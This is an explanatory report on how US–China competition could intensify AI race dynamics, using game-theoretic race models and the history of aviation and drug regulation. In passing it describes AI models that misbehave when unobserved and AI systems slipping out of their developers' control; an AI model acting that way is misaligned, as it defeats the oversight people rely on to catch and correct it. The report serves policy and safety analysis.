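# Why international competition over AI could intensify race dynamics compared with earlier technologies

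## What is a technology race, and why might it harm safety?

In a technology race, several developers try to reach the same capability first, and each sets its pace partly by what it believes the others are doing. Most developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are private companies. The leading ones work in the United States and China, whose governments both treat AI as a source of national power. Many researchers and officials fear that these conditions will make developers less careful, and that the two countries will find it harder to agree on precautions than rivals did with earlier technologies.

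A race can pressure a company to cut safety testing short. Suppose a company has finished training a new AI model. Its safety staff ask for two more months to test, for example, whether the model would help an amateur carry out a cyberattack or whether it does forbidden things when nobody is watching. The company then learns that a competitor will release a similar model in five weeks. It can finish the tests and release second, or it can release now and risk missing problems the tests would have found.

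The two months are part of the *safety tax*, which is the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up by being careful. The money pays for testers, and for chips that run tests when they could be serving customers. A developer gives up performance when it chooses a weaker version of a system that it understands better over a more capable one, a choice it often has. In the formal model of *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), the more capable version is more likely to win the race and also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both competitors. The company that waits therefore bears the whole burden of waiting, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes partly to its rival and to everyone else.

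A company with no competitors could bear this tax without losing customers. Once a rival is close, the company may lose the market because of the same two months. *Race dynamics* means this pressure on competitors to move faster and accept more risk because others may get there first. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, count race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

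The competitor can reason the same way. Both companies would like to test for eight weeks. The first cuts its tests to four weeks to launch ahead of the other, the second hears of this and cuts to three, and the first then cuts to two. Each cut makes sense given the one before it, but the companies end up releasing at about the same time, after a week of tests each, and neither gains an advantage. This is a *race to the bottom*, in which competitors cut safety in turn until all are less safe than each would have chosen.

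Real companies need not cut safety as far as they can. A faulty model can lose its maker customers and lead to lawsuits, so at some point saving another week is not worth the trouble. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks competition can even improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes his company's aim as a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety. This requires customers or regulators who can tell careful products from careless ones and reward the careful ones. In the same essay, Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and calls on developers to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this concern but objects to letting the companies set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

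The example assumes that more time leads to more safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the best objection to this assumption, although it argues against racing. Research on keeping AI under control may advance mainly when researchers have more capable systems to study and to use as assistants. If so, delaying those systems also delays safety research. This objection is less relevant to the company in the example, which already has its capable model and only has to decide whether to finish testing it. It applies more to proposals to slow the whole field.

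Competitors can avoid this decline in safety through *safety coordination*, which means agreeing on safety measures, or keeping to common ones, so that none loses by being careful. If both companies test for the full eight weeks, they launch in the same order as they would have otherwise, and both models are safer. They might coordinate through a promise to each other, an industry standard or a law that binds them both. They don't have to be friends or halt development. They could coordinate on common tests, or on *pacing*, Amodei's word for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But as Grey and Segerie observe, coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. Each company still has to believe that the other will finish testing before it launches.

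### The developers and what they are building

The best-known American AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and large internet companies such as Alibaba. The American and Chinese governments regulate these companies and also want the power their products may bring. Other places matter because of what they supply, above all Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Chips and the data centres that house them are called *compute*. Developers use this hardware to train and run AI models.

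*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term refers to different models from one year to the next. Many developers are aiming further, at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and matches the most competent people in every field of thought. *Superintelligence* would go further still and far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American official who uses the phrase may mean nothing so exotic.)

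One possible route from AGI to superintelligence is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little or no human work. Rendall and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI would write better AI software, help design better chips and help make more of them, all of which would lead to still better AI. If the loop ran fast enough, a lead of a few months could become very large, which gives developers a reason to try to start the loop first.

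*Loss of control* is an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Rendall and colleagues explain that control is difficult partly because training rewards a system for what it does and shows little of why it does it. Different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour in use. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the likelihood of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Careful training and inspection take time, and holding a model back means forgoing revenue, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to do less of the work that keeps a model under control.

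### Three contests under one name

People use "the AI race" to mean at least three things. Companies compete for customers and investors. States compete for general AI capability, hoping to gain economic and military power. Militaries compete for AI weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) treats the corporate and military races separately, but argues that in both, competing can serve each participant's short-term interest and still leave everyone worse off. The contest between states for general capability falls between the two, and writers often treat it as part of one or the other.

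These kinds of race are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A government can end a race to the bottom among its own firms by legally requiring every company on its territory to run the same tests. Militaries can at least bargain over a particular weapon that both sides can describe. Both remedies are harder to apply to a race for general AI capability, because no government stands above the United States and China, and the same model might write software for a bank one day and help plan a cyberattack the next. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than a weapon. It predicted many AI arms races rather than one, with a blurry line between civilian and military uses.

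Whether AI safety is unusually hard to coordinate across borders depends mainly on how states compete for general capability and how that competition affects companies. A government that fears falling behind may drop safety rules or never write them. The Trump administration, as Rendall and colleagues quote it, wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Competition also affects companies through what their leaders believe. When Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks for safety, he ruled out a full stop in the same essay, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even if held in good faith, that view means that how much an American company will sacrifice for safety depends on what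 it expects of developers in China.

Companies also influence governments. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI, two suppliers to the American military, pressed for a larger Pentagon budget for AI to counter China, and won large defence contracts in the same period. Their warnings could still be true, but both companies sell products that a government would buy if it thought it was in a race.

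### Talk of a race, a race, and a winner

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of race rhetoric, of a race itself, and of somebody winning it. Later writers have often blurred this distinction.

Talk of a race can itself do harm. If officials in one country declare that they mean to win, officials in the other have to plan for a rival that will not wait, whether or not the first government has changed anything. This is a version of the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. An actual race adds direct pressure to cut corners on safety and governance, and raises the risk of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, builds on Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's work and concludes that the race, "whether a mere narrative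 or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and cooperation less likely.

A race could also do harm even if every system worked as its makers intended, because the winner would hold a great deal of power over everyone else. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that this could harm the winning country itself, because a superintelligence under firm human control might concentrate enough power to destroy the liberal democracy that the project to build it was supposed to protect.

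The three dangers call for different responses. If each state mostly imagines the other's haste, better information about what the other is doing would remove much of the pressure. If the haste is real, they also need rules that both will keep. Neither information nor such rules would help much against the danger of one state winning the race, which calls for limits on what anyone may do with a lead.

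Whether there is an AI race depends on how strictly one defines "race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reserve "racing to AGI" for an actor whose decisions about AI are driven primarily by the wish to get there before others. They also hold that a race needs a finish line, so competition over gross domestic product does not count. For AGI, the finish line would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. By that standard, they saw no race to AGI under way in 2025. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Others object to the framing itself. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) called the "AI arms race" narrative a mistaken view of the risks that creates new ones, and an essay collection from the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, disputes that AI is a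 zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Race dynamics can arise without a race in the strict sense. A company with two months of tests left to run feels pressure to hurry once it believes a competitor is close, whether or not anyone is on course for world domination.

### What "harder to coordinate" means

This report examines the claim that AI safety is harder to coordinate than the safety of earlier technologies because the main developers are in rival states, the stakes are very high, and the technology develops rapidly. "Harder" can mean several things here.

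Competitors in an international AI race may have stronger reasons to cut back on safety. The same two-month delay for testing matters more if a government thinks it could endanger the country's security than if it only loses a company some sales. There may also be fewer ways to prevent these cuts. A country has courts, inspectors and fines to enforce its rules, but rival states can rely only on rules that both accept and can check. They may also have less time to agree, since a rule negotiated for one generation of models may fit the next one badly.

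High stakes supply most of the reasons to race, rivalry takes away tools for slowing down, and speed leaves less time to negotiate. These effects overlap, because rivalry also gives reasons to hurry and speed also raises the safety tax. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so even six weeks is a substantial delay.

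People who want their country to race accept most of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions that seem to make a race to superintelligence necessary also make it so dangerous. They conclude that mutual restraint is in both states' interest and achievable, provided that each can come to trust the other.

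High stakes could encourage agreement as well as haste, because a loss of control over AI would hurt the country that won the race along with everyone else. The rivals may also be in less of a hurry than they sound, and a country with a large enough lead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, however fast the technology moves. Nuclear weapons also involved bitter rivals and enormous stakes, yet the rivals agreed on some limits. For AI to intensify race dynamics more than earlier technologies did, it has to be worse in some respect that matters for reaching agreement, or combine difficulties that earlier technologies presented one or two at a time.

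## When do formal models predict that rivals will cut safety?

Rivals do not always race, and those that do may still keep some safety measures. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain why. A game theorist writes down who is competing, what each player can do and how much each would like every possible outcome, then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Models of AI races reach different conclusions on several points because they start from different assumptions, and none can be used to estimate how likely a real disaster is. They are useful for seeing which changes to a race would make the racers more careful.

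### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and several later papers extend its model. Each team has a capability, *c*, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect on the risk, because they never finish an AI.

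A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. The model measures *D* in the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.2 lets the leader take 0.2 more safety than the follower and still finish level. Suppose the leader chooses *s*. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it: the chance that the leader's AI works, times the value of living with it. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − *D* and finish first. It then has a working AI of its own with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what winning is worth. Undercutting pays only if

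*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply, *s* > *D*/*e*.

If the leader goes above *D*/*e*, the follower undercuts it and wins. If the leader stays below, it runs a risk that it had no need to run. So it picks

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*),

which is the highest safety level that the follower will not undercut, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is halved to 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower has no reason to undercut that level, because letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) and winning itself (0.4 − 0.2) are both worth 0.2 to it. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity.

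The follower loses in all these cases, but it still limits how careful the leader can be. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats this model as a special case of its own and also derives the follower's safety level, which is the leader's level times 1 − *e*. That gives 0 in the first example and 0.2 in the second. In both, the follower's score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

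Nobody knows how to measure a real lead in units of safety, so the 80% and 60% are not forecasts. The direction of the effects might still carry over to the real world. A leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger or when losing would matter less to its rival.

### More teams and more knowledge

The lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that capability decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. With *µ* = 2, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.67 if there are two teams and 0.33 if there are five. The paper also compares races in which teams know different amounts about capability. With *µ* = 2 and full enmity, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

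| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, but they make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first against four rivals than against one. With *µ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

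More surprisingly, the table also shows more danger when teams know more. Teams that know nothing about capability, including their own, can't tell whether cutting safety would help them win. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, any leader with a close rival cuts safety. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if all the teams are weak, which happens less often than two teams being close.

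Secrecy can be riskier than openness, though, when enmity is lower and capability matters less. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the effect of openness also depends on luck. In their version, the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. They use *decisiveness* to mean how strongly a state's score affects its chance of winning. If decisiveness is low, a little more speed hardly changes that chance, so the state has little reason to give up safety. Raising decisiveness usually raises the risk.

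In this model, openness may ease the pressure to cut safety by showing states that they are far apart, or it may show them that they are close, which leads both to cut safety sharply. When decisiveness is high, the second effect can outweigh the first, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is high. When decisiveness is lower, openness is safer than secrecy. The AI race is fairly decisive if developers can reliably increase capability by adding compute, and less so if the next advance depends on an idea that anyone might have.

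The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that fear of being behind can speed up a race, but it isn't clear that the United States made its missiles less safe as a result.

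The atomic bomb is the example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the estimates narrowed, the United States spent far more on building the bomb and relatively less on safety. It also entered the Second World War in those years, so the growing certainty can't fully explain the change. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these few cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't test it.

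### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a simpler model, two states each choose to be careful or to race. Each pair in the table below lists state A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Better communication wouldn't solve it, because even a state certain that its rival would be careful would do better by racing.

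This table leaves out the danger of the technology itself. Suppose that racing by either state creates a risk of disaster for both, with an expected cost of 2 to each. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs wherever anyone races gives a different game:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too (3 rather than 2). If B races, A still does better by racing (−1 rather than −2). Each state therefore wants to be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both are careful and one in which both race. This is called a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone.

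With these numbers, A does better by being careful if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to be careful. For any shared loss above 1, the required probability is 1 divided by the loss. A loss of 10 lowers it to 10%, but even a very large loss doesn't lower it to zero. If A is sure that B will race, A expects the same loss from disaster whatever it does, so the loss cancels out and A races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar cancellation to argue against the common intuition that a large enough catastrophe would deter everyone.

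The cancellation depends on A being unable to reduce the risk once B is racing. Suppose instead that one racer creates an expected cost of 2 to each state and two racers create a cost of 4. If B races, A now gets −2 by being careful and −3 by racing, so A does best to be careful whatever B does. Other numbers produce chicken, another of the games described in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, in which each side would like to race alone but would rather give way than have both race. Even when two states agree that AI is dangerous, which game they are in can therefore depend on how much danger the second racer adds.

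*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster must be before states would stop developing superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. The paper's formulas then imply that both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Both thresholds fall if the winner gains a smaller advantage over the loser. If one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races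 to overtake it.

The upper threshold depends on the questionable assumption that a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still has about an 18% chance of winning safely and preventing the disaster. A state that had really stopped would have no chance of winning. Setting the chance to zero brings the cancellation back, and each state would again race whenever it expected the other to. The lower threshold is more reliable because it only requires each state to prefer a joint pause to racing alone. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper also notes that governments act on the cost they perceive, which may differ from the real one.

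### When rivals can wait and respond

In all the models so far, the players choose once. In a real race, a developer can wait, learn more and react to its rival.

*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022 draft) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting may bring more knowledge and a safer system, but it also gives the rival time to catch up or deploy first.

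In this model, higher enmity either makes disaster more likely or has no effect. A narrow lead, however, is not always more dangerous than a wide one. A state that is far behind may give up, and two states that are level may both hold off on deploying their riskiest version because each has a fair chance of winning later. The danger comes from a state that is behind but already has a system that might work. If it hates losing enough, it will deploy a system it barely understands, and the leader may then hurry to deploy first. Catching up can make such a state more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a system it understands better.

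This qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' result that a longer lead never makes the leader less safe. In their model the follower can only give up or cut corners, while in the newer model it can also wait. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries might reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but that building trust between the rivals may work better. Their main results also hold with more than two racers, or when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. However, where several equilibria are possible, they study the one with the lowest risk, so the danger from real rivals could be greater than they predict.

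Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study Amodei's proposal for pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than full speed. The race has no finish line, and both firms earn profits throughout. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

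A firm that paces develops at a fraction *g* of full speed. If both firms pace, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from the other's progress, for a net loss of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If only one paces, its rival's progress harms it as much as before, so it loses the full (1 − *g*)*α*. If the danger, suitably averaged over the course of a race, is below the smaller loss, the firms can't sustain pacing from a level start. If it is between the two losses, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is above the larger loss, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing without limit is not.

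With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two costs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where the danger is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows down briefly and its rival keeps racing regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would instead respond by pacing as well once it caught up, the leader would do better to slow down. The middle range is therefore a stag hunt played over time. In a version of the model with a ceiling on the danger, the firms can enforce pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away.

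The closest thing to enmity here is *β*, the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. If the risk is constant once technology is ahead of safety, a higher *β* lowers the first cost and does not change the second. Firms that hurt each other more can therefore sustain pacing at lower levels of danger, because they gain less from racing together. The finding that enmity makes races more dangerous seems to depend on a prize that only one side can win.

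Information about a rival can also have opposite effects in single-round and repeated races. In the single-round model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability often makes a leader cut safety. In a repeated race, knowing what the rival is doing lets each side punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh test how much this matters by hiding each firm's progress until it deploys its model. When the danger is in the middle range, the firms can then sustain pacing only if progress is revealed soon enough, since a long delay lets a cheater build a large lead in secret. If the danger is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the delay.

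Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A more serious limitation is that safety research in their model advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If progress on safety requires more capable systems, as some opponents of slowing down argue, pacing would slow safety research too and be harder to sustain.

### When second place is worth something

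A race for one prize is an extreme case. The loser may still sell products, copy the winner's discoveries or share in the general prosperity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of these lowers *e*, so the leader can take more precautions. A developer's promise to share a very large profit with its rivals would have a similar effect, which is the idea behind *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

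*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that earn money from intermediate products in every round and divide the market according to their speed. A careful team is slower, so it loses income long before anyone wins. It still earns something, but it pays for its safety precautions in every round.

Having more than one finisher can also make a race more dangerous, because each could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser tests its technology too, so that overall safety depends on both states. Each state's own caution then protects it less, so each is less cautious. In the simplest case, where neither state knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, giving the loser as much influence on safety as the winner halves the safety level that both choose. The fall is smaller if both had more than enough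 safety beforehand. Having more than one winner therefore makes a race safer if it makes losing less bad, but more dangerous if it lets a second careless developer cause a disaster.

### When safety also improves performance

Armstrong and colleagues treat each unit of safety as a unit of lost speed. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a forum page about the model, objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. A company that catches a fault before launch may also avoid having to repair it later.

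It is easy to put this into the formula. Suppose that each unit of safety costs only *k* units of speed, with *k* below 1. The follower must now give up *D*/*k* of safety to overtake the leader, and the same reasoning as before gives

*s* = min(1, *D*/(*k* × *e*)).

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, halving the amount that safety slows teams doubles the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. If safety slows teams by only a fifth of the original amount, the leader can be completely safe. As long as extra safety reduces speed at all, the leader will still cut it when a rival is close enough. But teams take precautions that help them at least as much as they slow them, even without an agreement, so competition removes only the precautions that don't.

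Researchers can lower the safety tax by finding cheaper tests or more reliable ways to train models. But making the most powerful version of a technology somewhat less dangerous can backfire, according to Stafford and colleagues, because rivals may start to use it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen a weaker one. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states hold back from the most powerful version when each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, and both use it at every stage of the race when the risk is below about 17%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, while cutting it almost to zero would make one less likely. At higher enmity, the states are already willing to use more dangerous versions, so safety improvements start to reduce the overall danger sooner.

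## How did earlier industries keep safety under competition?

Drug companies gain a great deal by reaching the market first, yet they haven't abandoned clinical trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators in established industries make companies pay for much of the harm that unsafe products cause. Companies still race, but none can profitably go below a certain level of safety.

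Customers who know that a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy a different one. Liability law lets injured people sue, including people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Regulators can demand precautions before anyone gets hurt and punish companies that skip them.

### Why these incentives may be weaker for AI

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubt that these three incentives are strong enough for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as passengers can't judge the software that flies their plane. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor plan if the first failure might be a catastrophe. Developers may not know much more than customers, because they struggle to interpret what happens inside a model and can't test every possible input. An overconfident company may therefore release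 a dangerous system in good faith.

Liability works badly when the harm is very large. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse would cost it the same. Courts also find it hard to hold one company responsible for harm that many cause together, such as a loss of trust in what people read online.

Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and a company that dislikes the rules can move to another country. Very fast progress could weaken the safety incentives created by customers, courts and regulators all at once. If one system put a company years ahead of its competitors, the company might gain more by undermining them than by pleasing customers, and courts might be unable to enforce a judgment against it.

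Other industries have faced some of these problems. Patients in the 1930s couldn't judge whether a medicine was safe either, so governments made manufacturers prove it. The paper also dates from a time when few laws dealt specifically with AI. It assumes that being first is at least moderately valuable, though it acknowledges that companies that enter a market later often do better. The ease of moving abroad and the possibility of a sudden, very large lead are harder to address with examples from other industries.

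### When competitors cooperate

Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful. It gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only it races and *d* if both race. Askell and colleagues expect it to be careful when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

This gives five conditions that favour cooperation:

- **High trust:** the company thinks its rival is likely to be careful (a high *p*).
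- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both are careful (a high *a*).
- **Low exposure:** a company that is careful alone doesn't lose much (a high *b*).
- **Low advantage:** a company that races alone doesn't gain much (a low *c*).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both race (a low *d*).

In the stag hunt described earlier, *a* was 3, *b* was −2, *c* was 2 and *d* was −1, and being careful made sense for a player only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to be careful too. If being careful alone is slightly less harmful, so that *b* is −1.5, the required probability falls to one third. Lowering *c* from 2 to 1 instead has the same effect.

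A penalty can remove the need for the players to trust each other. If an authority takes more than 1 point from anyone who races, each player does better by being careful even when its rival races. But Askell and colleagues note that real companies can be careful to different degrees, may neglect safety without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept its word.

### Civil aviation

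The Paris Convention of 1919 set some of the first international rules for aviation, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. The Chicago Convention of 1944 led to the creation in 1947 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO's council first adopted common standards for accident investigation in April 1951, according to the standards' foreword, reproduced on the legal website Likumi.lv.

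ICAO's *Accident Investigation* requires the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each appoint a representative to take part. If a Chinese airline's American-built plane crashed in Kenya, for example, Kenya would lead the investigation and both American and Chinese officials could join it. Kenya would normally have to send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, and it would have to publish a final report within a year if possible. If it needed longer, it would have to publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash.

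Accident investigations under Annex 13 aim to prevent future accidents and do not assign blame or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. By contrast, erebus.co.nz's *History of Accident Investigation* describes American procedures from 1928 that told investigators to apportion blame, so that an accident might be 70% the pilot's fault and 30% due to the environment. An airline has less reason to hide its mistakes from an investigator who isn't trying to establish its guilt.

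Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Single years vary a lot. ICAO reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. The long-run improvement doesn't show how much shared investigation contributed. Barnett also credits better technology, training and the work of American safety agencies.

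Several things let airlines be cautious without falling behind competitors. A crash is almost impossible to hide, it kills paying customers, and the airline's own regulator can ground its planes. New aircraft take years to develop, so a few extra months of testing rarely decide who wins. The Chicago Convention also gives countries a reason to meet common standards. A state has to accept another's airworthiness certificates only if the rules behind them meet the international minimum, so a country with lax rules risks having its airlines shut out of foreign airports.

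The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) depends mostly on national authorities for enforcement. It audits them, and their average score in 2025 was only 69%. In 2018–2022, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the group of countries with the worst safety records as in the group with the best, which included the United States and China.

Cooperation has also been weakest where accidents are politically sensitive. ICAO said in March 2026 that some states had ended investigations early or handed them to other bodies, so final reports came late or never. It was responding to recent crashes that may have been deliberate attacks. New guidance, effective November 2028, suggests that a state with a conflict of interest could hand the investigation to another state or invite outside observers. A serious AI incident could easily raise similar suspicions, especially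 if it involved a cyberattack or a military system.

According to The Free Press Journal, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, cited aviation in December 2026 as proof that strict safety rules and innovation can coexist. He also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

### Medicines

The first federal drug law in the United States, passed in 1906, didn't require companies to give the government any information before selling a medicine. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, describes how officials tried to stop Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, from selling an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. To win, they had to prove that he knew it was worthless. They showed the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it to the jury, which still found in his favour.

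A bill to replace the law reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The product killed 107 people, many of them children. The following year, Congress passed a new law requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it.

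Under this law, a drug was still approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond in time. Even so, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, was able to use the law to keep thalidomide off the American market. In Western Europe, where a German company sold the drug as a sleeping pill, it caused malformations in thousands of babies. News of Kelsey's decision helped Congress pass stronger rules in 1962. Companies then had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA approved it.

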